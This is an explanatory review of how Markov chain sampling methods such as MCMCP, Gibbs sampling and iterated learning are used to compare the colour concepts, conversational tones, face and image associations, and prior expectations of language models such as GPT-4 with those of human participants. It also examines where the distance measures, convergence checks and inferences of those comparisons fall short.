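A language model can take a participant's place in a chain. The computer shows it two colour codes or two pictures, and its answer decides where the chain goes next. If people and a model answer the same question about the same stimulus space, differences in wording or in the choice of stimuli can't explain why their samples differ. But the samples can still differ because the model answers more or less consistently than people do, or because the researchers combined the model's answers differently from people's.

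### Four ways to ask GPT-4 about a strawberry

Zhu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. They took six of the eight words from the colour experiment by Harrison and colleagues and questioned GPT-4 in four ways:

- In direct prompting, GPT-4 gave a full HSL code for the word.
- In direct sampling, the computer picked a random colour, GPT-4 said whether it matched the word, and the researchers kept the colours that got a "yes".
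- In MCMC, GPT-4 chose between the current colour and a proposed one, like a participant in MCMCP.
- In Gibbs sampling, GPT-4 saw a code with one number missing and filled it in, much as a participant in GSP moves a slider.

In Zhu and colleagues' example for "strawberry", the Gibbs chain starts with a hue of 270 and a saturation of 50, a purple. GPT-4 sets the missing lightness to 50, then changes the hue to 0 and the saturation to 75, so one pass through the dimensions turns the purple into a red. GPT-4 gives the same red when asked directly for the colour of a strawberry.

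Each method ran for 500 steps. The researchers ran every method except direct prompting four times, from different starting points. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 1.0, so that GPT-4's answers followed the probabilities it had learned.

The Gibbs chains typically settled within 10 steps, and the MCMC chains took longest. Fast convergence isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that always filled in the same number would also settle almost at once, with no spread in its samples. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) deals with how to tell such deterministic answers from random ones.

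GPT-4's MCMC chains also usually took smaller steps than the human ones. Nine out of ten proposals came from a normal distribution with a variance of 30, which is a standard deviation of about 5.5 points on each scale, compared with 30 points in the human experiment. GPT-4's chains therefore relied on the remaining proposals, which were random jumps, to move between parts of the colour space.

### Measuring the distance

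To compare GPT-4 with people, Zhu and colleagues divided the colour space into 1,800 bins, each covering 20 degrees of hue, 10 points of saturation and 10 of lightness. They worked out what share of the samples fell into each bin and calculated the Hellinger distance between the two sets of shares. If p and q are the human and model shares of a bin, then

H² = ½ Σ (√p − √q)² = 1 − Σ √(pq)

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no bin in common. For example, if a person's probabilities for red, pink and green are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a model's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, H² is 0.21 and H is 0.46. So even a model that ranks the colours in the opposite order gets a fairly low distance if it uses the same three bins.

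The second measure is the straight-line distance between the two modes. Here are the Hellinger distances, with the mode distances in brackets:

| Word | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | MCMC | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 (9.2) | 0.96 (4.6) | 0.85 (4.0) | 0.95 (7.7) |
| Lemon | 1.00 (13.5) | 0.99 (5.0) | 0.95 (3.2) | 1.00 (9.3) |
| Strawberry | 0.80 (5.1) | 0.93 (5.5) | 0.93 (4.7) | 0.93 (9.1) |
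| Grass | 1.00 (6.3) | 0.99 (5.9) | 0.98 (5.5) | 0.99 (6.5) |
| Eggshell | 0.98 (3.7) | 1.00 (4.9) | 0.96 (5.7) | 0.87 (3.6) |
| Lavender | 1.00 (5.4) | 0.87 (3.8) | 0.81 (5.8) | 0.97 (3.6) |

MCMC came closest to the human distribution for four of the six words, and closest to the human mode for four. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two methods that adapt to earlier answers, MCMC and Gibbs sampling, clearly beat the two that don't. The table supports this only for MCMC. Averaged over the six words, the distance from the human mode is 4.8 for MCMC, 5.0 for direct sampling (asking yes or no about random colours), 6.6 for Gibbs sampling and 7.2 for direct prompting. Direct sampling therefore did better than Gibbs sampling and nearly as well as MCMC, although it doesn't adapt.

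Direct prompting, which only asks for a single best colour, has the lowest Hellinger distance in the table, 0.80 for "strawberry". A model that gave the same red every time could get that score if a modest share of the human samples fell in the same bin. A lower distance therefore doesn't reliably mean that a model's spread of colours is closer to people's.

The mode distances are hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues don't give a unit. If the unit is one point on the HSL scales, even the 13.5 for "lemon" is a small difference in shade. If the unit is one step on the grid, where the largest possible distance is about 21, GPT-4's color for "lemon" is very different from the human one.

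### Would two identical concepts look any closer?

Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of 71 fixed colours correlated with human ratings, so the model must know something about which colours people associate with which words. Yet most of the Hellinger distances lie between 0.8 and 1, as if GPT-4 and people had almost nothing in common. The distances might be this large for several reasons.

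One is that a limited number of samples can't fill many bins evenly. Even if two sets of samples come from the same distribution, some bins will by chance contain samples from only one set. The human experiment ran five aggregated chains of 30 steps per word, so it produced at most 150 samples to set against the 500 in each GPT-4 chain. If both sets were independent samples from a single distribution, spread evenly over some number of bins, the distances would come out at about these values:

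| Bins the concept fills | H² | H |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 1,800 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The table gives both H² and H because Zhu and colleagues define H² but don't say which of the two they report. The pattern agrees with a result in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) that the squared gap between a sample and its source is roughly proportional to the number of bins in use divided by the number of samples. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives a corrected estimate for this situation that treats nearly empty bins differently from well-filled ones.

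Two identical concepts would look very far apart if they covered the whole colour space, but a concept such as "strawberry" covers only a small part of it. A range of 60 degrees of hue, 40 points of saturation and 40 of lightness fills only 48 bins, so 500 independent samples are plenty for a concept of that size.

However, successive samples in a chain aren't independent. If the 500 GPT-4 samples were equivalent to 25 independent ones and the 150 human samples to 50, H² for a concept that fills 50 bins would rise from 0.07 to 0.52, and H from 0.27 to 0.72.

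Another reason is that each human sample was an average of several people's responses, which narrows the distribution, while each GPT-4 sample was a single answer. For a bell-shaped distribution in three dimensions and averages of ten responses, H² between the original and averaged distributions is 0.56, regardless of the number of samples. Zhu and colleagues give the number of responses as five, which would make H² 0.36. They chose the aggregated data because those colours had the highest ratings, but the unaggregated GSP data would have been a fairer match for a model that answers once per step.

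The Hellinger distance also ignores how close two bins are. If people give lemons a lightness of 59 and GPT-4 gives them 61, the two colours fall into different bins, and the distance is the same as if one were yellow and the other purple. Two narrow distributions centred on slightly different shades could therefore have a distance of nearly 1.

Chance and averaging alone probably can't explain the values of 0.99 and 1.00, so some of the colours must really have differed, but we can't tell by how much. Zhu and colleagues don't report the human-to-human baseline we would need to find out. They could have calculated one by splitting the human chains into two groups and measuring the distance between them on the same grid, with equal numbers of samples. A distance of 0.8 for GPT-4 would be a good result if people differed from each other by 0.7, but a bad one if they differed by 0.2. Without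 the baseline, we can rank the four ways of questioning GPT-4, but we can't tell whether GPT-4 shares the human concepts.

### Newer colour comparisons

More recently, Cherep, Maes and Singh repeated the colour chains with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*. They used all eight words from the human experiment and showed the model coloured tiles instead of codes. For each word, they ran ten chains of 2,000 choices. The samples clustered around the expected colours, such as a saturated yellow for "lemon" and a light purple for "lavender". The researchers ran this as a test of the method and judged the results by eye, so they didn't measure the distance from the human samples either.

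Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) provide a human baseline in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, but they don't use chains. They asked 325 people to each pick the best colour for 15 words from a list of 100, using the 480-colour board of a party game. After they excluded nine people who reported colour blindness, every word had at least 20 answers. To calculate the baseline, they left out one person at a time and measured how far that person's answer was from everyone else's.

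The researchers then tested 162 models of the CLIP type, which turn words and pictures into lists of numbers that can be compared. For each word, they ranked the 480 colours by how closely each colour's numbers matched the word's. The models did well on foods and plants but diverged from the human baseline on abstract words, subjective words and pop culture. When they were badly wrong, they often chose the same blue. Models trained on carefully filtered data made fewer of these severe errors than models trained on larger, unfiltered collections.

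This study also measures how far apart two colours are, so a close answer counts as a small error. But it measures that distance on a chromaticity diagram, which leaves out brightness. Brown is essentially dark orange, so a model that chose orange for "chocolate" might have only a small error.

### Sentences and their tones

Unlike colours, the tones of sentences have no obvious dimensions. In *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs*, Huang, van Rijn and colleagues (2024) therefore let participants supply both the words for tones and the sentences. One person reads a sentence and names its tone with an adjective. The next person sees only the adjective and writes a sentence in that tone. Someone else then names the tone of the new sentence, and so on.

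This is a Gibbs sampler with two dimensions, the sentence S and the tone T. Naming a tone draws from p(T|S), and writing a sentence draws from p(S|T). Alternating between them leaves the joint distribution of sentences and tones unchanged, just as redrawing hue and lightness in turn did for colours. Suppose there are only two sentences and two tones, and 100 chains are spread out like this:

| | "Thank you so much!" | "I can't wait!" |
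|---|---|---|
| Grateful | 40 | 5 |
| Excited | 10 | 45 |

People call "Thank you so much!" grateful 80% of the time, and a request for a grateful sentence produces "Thank you so much!" 40 times out of 45, so on average neither step changes the counts.

The example assumes that both tasks draw on one joint distribution. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) point out that a language model's answers may not fit any single joint distribution. If every answer remains possible, the chain still settles, but into a compromise between the answers to the different questions.

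For instance, a model might name tones exactly as in the table but always write "Thank you so much!" when asked for a grateful sentence and "I can't wait!" when asked for an excited one. "Thank you so much!" would then make up only a third of its sentences instead of half. The sentence would always match the tone after a writing step but only sometimes after a naming step, so no single table could describe both. People could be inconsistent in this way too, especially when one person writes a sentence and another names its tone.

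### Forty-five tones or nine?

Huang and colleagues ran 90 chains with 955 native English speakers in the United Kingdom. Each chain had 50 steps of naming a tone and 50 of writing a sentence, which gave 4,500 tone words and 4,500 sentences in total. An automatic filter kept people from submitting very short sentences, misspelt adjectives, profanity or a word they had just been shown. GPT-4 then completed the same number of chains with nearly the same instructions.

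The human tone words had an entropy of 5.48 bits, equivalent to using about 45 tones equally often. GPT-4's had an entropy of 3.10 bits, equivalent to using about 9. GPT-4's three most common tones were "excited" (25%), "grateful" (11%) and "concerned" (7%). The top three for people were "grateful" (4%), "excited" (3%) and "happy" (3%).

Unlike the colour study, this one reports how consistent each group's responses are. When the researchers repeatedly split each group's data in half, the frequencies of the tone words in the two halves correlated at .91 for people and .87 for GPT-4. The correlation between people and GPT-4 was only .39, so chance can't explain the difference between them.

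It is less clear that GPT-4's idea of tone is narrower than a person's. A group's entropy is the average entropy of its members plus the extra variety that comes from differences between them. If the participants fell into five equal groups with no tone words in common, and each person were exactly as varied as GPT-4 (3.10 bits), the differences between groups would add 2.32 bits. The entropy for everyone together would then be 5.42 bits, which is nearly the figure that Huang and colleagues found.

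The data can't rule this out, because each participant named only about five tones. Even someone who gave five different answers would have a measured entropy of only 2.32 bits, which is lower than GPT-4's. A fair comparison between one model and one person would need a long chain from each of several people.

Thousands of answers from GPT-4 aren't a substitute for answers from a group of people. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), a study of strategic games, found that human participants differed from one another, while simulated participants run on language models were much alike. This doesn't matter for some purposes. For example, someone checking whether GPT-4's text covers the range of tones in British English can compare it with the whole group, since one model writes for many people.

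The settings also affect the gap. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 to get more varied answers, but any temperature below 1 makes a model's answers less varied than its learned probabilities would produce. For one-word answers, 0.8 has the same effect as a choice parameter γ of 1.25, which would turn probabilities of .6, .3 and .1 into about .65, .28 and .07. The effect is mild, but it applies at every step of the chain. The researchers list testing only one temperature and one model as limitations. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that how well models capture the diversity of human word associations varies considerably with the model, its settings and the cue word.

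Training a model to follow instructions may also narrow its answers. Choi and colleagues asked two versions of a small Llama model for random numbers. The version trained to follow instructions gave more biased answers, and Gibbs sampling didn't fully correct the bias. GPT-4 was trained this way too, so low entropy in its answers may reflect habits from that training more than what it has learned about tone.

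Finally, the entropy measures the variety of words, so it rises when one person calls a tone "happy" and another calls the same tone "joyful", even though they mean the same thing.

### From "joyful" to "proud"

To compare meanings more directly, Huang and colleagues collected the most frequent tones from both sets of chains, 40 in all, and randomly chose 40 sentences from people and 40 from GPT-4. Another 275 people rated how strongly each sentence expressed each tone, on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 did the same. Each tone then had 80 average ratings from people and 80 from GPT-4, and the correlation between them measures agreement on that tone:

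| Tone | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Joyful | .89 |
| Pleased | .89 |
| Happy | .87 |
| Reflective | .49 |
| Apologetic | .46 |
| Proud | .30 |

This comparison is fairer than the one between entropies, because people and GPT-4 judged the same sentences and averaging removes most of the differences between people. It suggests that GPT-4 understands many tones it rarely names. The overall structure was also similar for people and GPT-4. Both separated positive tones from negative ones, and the similarities between pairs of tones correlated at .81.

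Sometimes several words from one side had the same closest match on the other. People's "grateful", "joyful" and "happy" were all closest to GPT-4's "pleased", while GPT-4's "irritated", "annoyed" and "disappointed" were all closest to people's "angry". "Proud" was more neutral for GPT-4 than for people.

The correlation for "proud" may be low only because hardly any of the 80 sentences sounded proud. Nearly all the ratings would then be low, and the small differences between them would be mostly noise. Splitting the human raters into two halves and comparing the halves' ratings for each tone would test this. If people also agreed with one another at only .30 on "proud", GPT-4 would be doing as well as anyone could.

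### Pictures, one slider at a time

Cherep and colleagues ran much larger experiments with pictures. They tested four vision-language models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 235B. The 23 targets included "trustworthy" and "criminal" for faces, "beautiful" and "cheap" for art, "authentic" and "manipulated" for photographs, and "sittable" and "breakable" for objects. Each of these four categories had its own ten sliders, which controlled the image generator FLUX.

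Moving a slider turned out to be impractical for the models. They went back and forth, tried the ends of the scale and took ever smaller steps, and each new position meant generating another picture. The researchers therefore combined the one-dimension-at-a-time structure of GSP with the two-way choice of MCMCP:

1. Set all ten sliders to random values between 0 and 1.
2. Take the next slider and draw a new value for it at random from the whole range.
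3. Generate one picture with the old value and one with the new value, leaving the other nine sliders alone.
4. Show the model both pictures in random order and ask which better fits the target.
5. Keep the value behind the chosen picture and return to step 2.

Every value is equally likely to be proposed, regardless of the current value, so the proposals are symmetric. If the model's choices follow Barker's rule, the chain samples from the model's concept distribution over the ten sliders. A slider that doesn't affect the model's choices will be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its median will be 0.5. For each target, each model completed ten chains of 2,000 choices, and each chain passed through the sliders 200 times.

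These are some of the medians for faces:

| Target and slider | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun: smiling | .82 | .82 | .85 | .87 |
| Intelligent: eyeglasses | .85 | .74 | .80 | .75 |
| Hardworking: eyeglasses | .68 | .79 | .72 | .76 |
| Attractive: smiling | .38 | .45 | .33 | .64 |
| Attractive: East Asian | .35 | .25 | .16 | .34 |
| Criminal: feminine | .41 | .35 | .30 | .23 |
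| Criminal: masculine or receding hairline | .47 | .63 | .87 | .62 |

Eyeglasses were also the strongest association for "serious", and smiling for "trustworthy". For art, ornate detail was the strongest association for "beautiful". The models tended to associate "manipulated" photographs with black and white, very dark shadows and the noise left by enlarging an image. Neither "authentic" nor "cheap" was clearly associated with any feature.

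### What the demographic findings rest on

The most troubling results concern ethnicity and gender. For "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking", all four models had medians below 0.5 on the slider labelled "East Asian" and on the one labelled "masculine or receding hairline". But for "youthful", three of the four models were well above 0.5 on the "East Asian" slider. The "feminine" slider was below 0.5 for "criminal" in all four models and, more weakly, for "intelligent".

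Because the models agree, these are unlikely to be accidents of a single chain. But all four models judged pictures from the same sliders, so a flaw in a slider would skew all their results in the same way. The researchers named the sliders by having a program compare the pictures with a list of candidate labels. For the "East Asian" slider, the next-best labels were "bloodshot eyes" and "freckled skin". For the eyeglasses slider, they were three kinds of beard. A model that seems to rate East Asian faces as less attractive may partly be reacting to bloodshot eyes. Faces that differed only in the feature in question would be a better test.

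Many of the face chains also hadn't settled. R̂ was above the usual limit of 1.1 for 49% of GPT-5.4's slider results, 62% of Claude's, 81% of Qwen3-VL's and 90% of Gemini's. Gemini also had the most extreme medians, including the .87 for "criminal", so its exact figures are the least reliable.

Cherep and colleagues describe the associations as candidates for further study. Their experiments don't show where an association came from or whether it would affect a real decision, such as which job applicant a model recommends.

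### How much do the models agree?

For each target, the researchers ranked the sliders by their medians and compared the rankings between models. The correlations between pairs of models were highest for the photographs (.42 to .69), lower for faces and objects (.30 to .56), and lowest for art (.07 to .30). Cherep and colleagues suggest that models agree when a concept has a clear visual signature, such as the traces of editing, and pick up on different features when the concept is vague.

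Poor convergence may also explain some of the low correlations for art, because unsettled chains add noise and the art chains of Gemini and Qwen3-VL were among the least settled. It can't explain all of them, since Claude's and GPT-5.4's art chains had mostly settled and those two still correlated at no more than .30. However, many of their medians for art were close to 0.5, and a ranking of near ties is mostly chance. Correlating two halves of one model's chains would show how much agreement is possible.

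Even if models agreed strongly with one another, we could infer little about people from that. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how language models and humans describe abstract concepts, and the models correlated much more with one another than with humans, although they came from different companies.

### Does direct questioning miss anything?

Cherep and colleagues argue that their chains reveal associations that direct questions don't. They tested this with two simpler methods that vary one slider while the other nine stay fixed. In one, the model rated each picture from 1 to 10. In the other, it chose between pairs of pictures, and the researchers fitted a straight line to its preferences along the slider.

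Both methods gave flatter distributions than the chains. They disagreed most with the chains on targets whose sliders were correlated in the samples (a rank correlation of .63). This makes sense because a chain can reveal that, for a model, two features fit a target only in combination. Glasses might make a face look more trustworthy if it is old but not if it is young, and a method that treats each slider separately would average out this difference.

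The ratings can look flatter than the chain even when both come from the same preference, so flatness isn't necessarily a failure. The researchers turned the ratings into weights, so a face with glasses that scored 8 counted twice as much as the same face without glasses that scored 4. A model that gives those ratings might still choose the face with glasses nine times out of ten. The paired choices avoid this problem, but a straight line can't represent a preference for the middle of a slider, such as a slight smile.

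Both methods used pictures, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would have answered if asked in words which faces look trustworthy.

### The missing people

The picture experiments had no human participants, so they are useful as audits of the models but don't measure how far the models are from people. A median of .25 may be worrying whatever people think, but it doesn't show whether the model copied a human stereotype, exaggerated it or acquired one of its own.

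Six of the eight face words also appeared in the human experiments by Harrison and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. The chains from the American participants and from all four models linked "intelligent" with glasses and "fun" with smiling. The participants' chains also linked "attractive" with smiling, but three of the four models had medians below 0.5 on the smiling slider. This could be a real difference between people and models, or it could come from the older generator, in which women smiled more than men, or from the way FLUX draws a smile.

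Comparing people's and models' ratings can't fully replace comparing their choices. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) reports that models of this kind systematically overrate facial attractiveness, and that only a handful of studies have directly compared human and model judgements of social traits. Choices between two faces can't reveal overrating, because adding the same amount to every face's attractiveness doesn't change which face a model chooses. Conversely, a model's average rating could match the human average even if the model preferred quite different faces.

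As Cherep and colleagues point out, people could go through the same procedure with the same sliders, which would make the results directly comparable. Repeating all the face chains for one group would take 160,000 choices. At five seconds each, that is about 220 hours of participants' time, or half an hour from each of 440 people.

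## Can chains recover prior expectations, and when does a model give a false one?

The chains described so far estimate which colours, faces or sentences fit a word. A related procedure estimates a prior, which is what a person or model expects before seeing the evidence. For example, someone guessing how long a 39-year-old man will live relies mostly on what she already knows about life spans. Sampling this prior from both people and a model would let us compare the two.

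### Learning from the last learner

In iterated learning, a learner sees some data and infers a hypothesis that could explain them. The learner or a computer then produces new data from that hypothesis, and the next learner sees only those data. Researchers first used the idea to model how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a closely related method, serial reproduction, in 1932. One person reproduces a story or drawing from memory, and the next person reproduces that version.

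Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain leads. They assume that all learners share a prior p(h) over hypotheses and know the probability p(d|h) that hypothesis h produces data d. By Bayes' rule, a learner who has seen d should give h the posterior probability

p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d)

where p(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. They also assume that learners sample from the posterior, which is another case of probability matching.

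Suppose the hypotheses in many parallel chains already follow the prior. The data they produce then follow p(d), so the next learners choose h with probability

Σ_d p(h|d) p(d) = Σ_d p(d|h) p(h) = p(h)

The last step works because the probabilities of all the possible data under one hypothesis sum to one. The prior is therefore a stationary distribution, and the chain settles into it as long as it can reach every hypothesis. Like the chains of sentences and tones, this is Gibbs sampling with two dimensions, here the hypothesis and the data.

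For example, suppose learners think there is a 75% chance that a coin is fair and a 25% chance that it has two heads, and each learner sees one flip. Tails proves that the coin is fair. Heads lowers the probability that it is fair to .375 / (.375 + .25), or 60%. A chain on "fair" produces heads half the time, and the next learner switches to "two-headed" in 40% of those cases, so the chain moves with probability 20%. A chain on "two-headed" always produces heads, so it moves to "fair" with probability 60%. If 75 chains are on "fair" and 25 are on "two-headed", on average 15 move each way and the totals still match the prior.

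### Picking the likeliest hypothesis

If learners always pick the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, the chain may settle somewhere quite different.

With one flip per learner, "fair" is always the more likely hypothesis, so every learner chooses it. With two flips, a pair of heads makes "two-headed" 57% probable, so the learner switches. A two-headed coin can only produce more heads, so the chain never switches back, and every chain eventually ends on "two-headed". With the same 75% prior for "fair", the long-run share of learners who choose "fair" can therefore be 100% or zero, depending only on how many flips each learner sees.

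Griffiths and Kalish give a less extreme example with two languages. Each learner hears one utterance, the languages agree on half the objects, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. If learners sample, a prior of 60% for the first language leads to 60% of learners speaking it. If they pick the likelier language, the formula gives about 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%. The chain still favours the language with the higher prior, but we can no longer recover the prior from it.

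### Life spans, Pharaohs and cakes

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, tested the theory by having people learn the relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship a chain started with, people eventually produced one in which both quantities rose together in a straight line. This fits other evidence that people find such relationships easiest to learn.

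A later experiment is a stricter test, because the right answers are known. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, asked 35 people in Australia and the United States to predict everyday quantities, including life spans, the box-office takings of films, the reigns of Pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. For life spans, participants saw a man's current age and predicted his age at death. The computer then picked the next man's age at random between zero and that prediction, since we are equally likely to meet someone at any point in his life. Each participant made 20 predictions per quantity, with the quantities mixed together.

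The starting value had no detectable effect after one to four predictions. For six quantities, the researchers also calculated how people would have answered if they had known the real distribution and sampled from the posterior. These calculated answers explained between 79% (film running times) and 99% (box-office takings and lengths of reigns) of the variation in people's actual answers.

Under a rival theory, each person remembers only a couple of examples and answers with the smallest one still possible. Someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 would predict 70 for a man of 50. The next man would be 70 or younger, so she would predict 70 again, and would keep doing so for the rest of the chain. A group of such people could still produce a wide distribution, because each would repeat a different number.

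Lewandowsky and colleagues therefore looked at each person's last ten predictions. For four of the six quantities, at least 30 of the 35 participants tended to give higher predictions when they saw higher values, so they weren't just repeating one remembered number. For the other two, life spans and running times, even someone with perfect knowledge would give nearly constant predictions over much of the range.

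The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe the prior or how people turn it into answers. They can say only that people behaved as if they knew the real distributions and sampled from their posteriors, because a different prior combined with a different way of answering could have produced the same results.

### GPT-4 takes the learner's place

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran similar chains with GPT-4. Each task had 100 chains of 12 steps, with the temperature at 1:

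| Task | What GPT-4 predicted | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | How often a protein would turn a gene on or off | Similar distributions |
| Coin flips | The number of heads in 100 flips, after 10 flips | Both mostly near 0% or 100% heads |
| Everyday quantities | The same six quantities as in the human study | Same peaks, but sometimes a different spread |

Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye because the human results were available to them only as published graphs. The clearest difference was in predictions of how long Pharaohs reigned. People overestimate these reigns, apparently because they think of modern life spans, and GPT-4's predictions were more accurate. Adjusting GPT-4 to match the human prior would have made these predictions worse.

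The researchers also used the causal prior from the chains to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about causes. For proteins that turn a gene on, the predictions correlated with the answers at .86, compared with .85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that turn a gene off, the correlations were .79 with the prior from the chains and .72 with the equal-likelihood prior, but the typical error was slightly larger with the prior from the chains. These results are only weak evidence that the chains recovered GPT-4's prior expectations.

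Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to events that haven't happened. They gave GPT-4 a year for human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow, and the median answer was 2042. To continue the chain, the computer picked a new year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. A uniform choice makes sense for the age of a man we happen to meet, but we have no similar reason to think human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any point before superhuman AI. If GPT-4 expects the two to come close together, its p(d|h) differs from the one the computer samples from. The proof no longer applies in that case, and 2042 may not be the median of GPT-4's prior.

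### Coins that always land heads

The coin result is odd if taken literally, because it would mean that GPT-4 expects most coins to land nearly always heads or nearly always tails. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu offer the simpler explanation that the model may just be repeating the proportion it has seen, which would give the same result.

Suppose such a model sees 7 heads in 10 flips and predicts 70 in 100. The computer then simulates 10 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and gets, say, 8 heads, so the model now predicts 80. In general, if the model has seen k heads in N flips, the next number of heads is

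k′ ~ Binomial(N, k/N)

The average of k′ is N × k/N, which is k, so the average over many chains never changes, although individual chains drift up and down. But a chain that reaches 0 heads can't leave, because the model predicts 0 and the computer can then produce only tails. A chain that reaches N heads can't leave either. A chain anywhere else always has some chance of reaching 0 or N, so every chain eventually gets stuck at one of them.

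Let P be the proportion of chains that end at N heads. The rest end at 0, so the final average is P × N. This has to equal the starting number of heads, k₀, because the average never changes. So

P = k₀ / N

If the chains start at 5 heads out of 10, half end with all heads and half with all tails. About 60% are stuck at one of these extremes after 12 rounds of flips, and more than 99% after 50. The model has no expectations about coins, but this result looks like a strong belief that they are biased.

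### Changing the starting point

The formula suggests a test. If a model samples from its posterior, its chains should reach the same distribution from any reasonable starting point, whereas a model that copies will end at all heads more often when it starts with more heads. Cui and Yu tried different starting values with six models, again at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Where the coin chains ended |
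|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails, depending on the start |
| GPT-4o | All heads, whatever the start |
| Gemma 2 2B | Like GPT-4o, but avoiding all heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Spread around 50% heads |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low proportions of heads |

GPT-4o mini clearly failed, and its results closely followed the formula for copying. GPT-4o passed only because it avoided predicting 0 heads. Its chains could therefore leave all tails but not all heads, and they all ended up at all heads. Cui and Yu don't believe that GPT-4o has a prior that every coin lands heads. So a result that depends on the starting point is good evidence that the chain isn't sampling a prior, but a result that doesn't depend on it is much weaker evidence that the chain is.

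They didn't test the original GPT-4, so we don't know whether its coin result was false too. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at 30%, 50% and 70% heads, so they could check this by looking at the three groups separately. If GPT-4 was copying, the groups should still average about 30%, 50% and 70% heads at the end.

All six models passed the test on life expectancy. The closest equivalent to copying here is to choose the life span that makes the observed age most probable. If a man lives to L, the chance of meeting him at any particular age is about 1/L, which is highest when L is as small as possible, at his current age. A model that answered this way would predict that everyone is about to die, and its chains would shrink towards age 1. None of the models did this, presumably because they have learned roughly how long people live.

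However, a model could pass this test without sampling. Suppose it predicted 78 for every man under 78. Every chain that reached 78 would stay there, whatever its starting point, and the answers would have no spread. A wider distribution could also be misleading if the model always gave the same answer for the same age. Asking the same question many times would reveal this, because a model that samples should give different answers.

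The starting point can also matter when a model works on ordinary text. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence or translate it into another language and back. Some chains ended up repeating a few sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment stopped. The temperature and the first sentence both affected how varied the results were. The chains may have been too short for the first sentence's effect to fade, so this dependence doesn't necessarily mean that a model is answering deterministically.

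### When a match with people means little

If a person and a model produce the same distribution, they may share a prior, but they may also have reached that distribution in different ways. One might expect extreme proportions while the other copies what it sees. Or both might copy, in which case we can't infer from the match what either expects.

The human evidence on coins doesn't settle this. Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4 with the probability phrases in a large collection of British texts, and with chains in which people estimated how often each of two words named an object. But people who copied the proportions they saw would also produce chains that drift to the extremes. Researchers would need to vary the starting point and repeat questions, with people as well as with the model, before treating such chains as a human reference.

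Models may also have trouble sampling from a distribution even when they know it. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Gemini, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models to draw from simple distributions, such as the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability. The models often described the distribution correctly but didn't follow it, and changing the temperature didn't solve the problem. When a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained to reason had to answer immediately, it gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. The version without that later training gave it 13%, much closer to the correct 10%. Predicting a life span is a different task, but iterated learning also needs answers that vary in the right proportions.

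Researchers' settings sometimes remove the variation from a model's answers. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), pairs of people and pairs of Llama 3 models adapted an artificial language while using it in a guessing game. The models' languages were less varied than the people's, but this may be partly because the researchers had set Llama to always give its most probable answer.

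### Do the answers fit one prior?

As with the sentences and tones, a chain can settle even if the answers behind it are inconsistent. For a prior, we can check this by using Bayes' rule to work backwards:

prior odds = posterior odds / likelihood ratio

After seeing one head, the learners who had to decide between a fair and a two-headed coin thought "fair" was 60% probable, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A fair coin is half as likely as a two-headed one to produce that head, so the prior odds are 1.5 / 0.5, or 3 to 1, which is the 75% we started with. After two heads, the probability of "fair" should fall to 43%. If a model still gave 60%, its prior odds would seem to be 1.5 / 0.25, or 6 to 1.

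No single prior fits both answers. If the model sampled with these probabilities, a chain with one flip per step would settle at 75% "fair", and a chain with two flips would settle at 86%. Varying the amount of data per step is therefore another useful test, because a learner who samples from a consistent posterior should produce the same result regardless of the amount.

A language model's answers can be inconsistent in more ways when there are more than two unknowns. Choi and colleagues describe two conditions under which the answers would all fit one joint distribution. The order in which the prompt lists the known facts must not affect the answer, and the probability of a complete set of answers must not depend on which one the model gives last. They say that models generally don't meet these conditions. Revising the answers in a fixed order can therefore lead to a different distribution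 from revising them in a random order, so part of what looks like the model's prior may come from the researcher's procedure.

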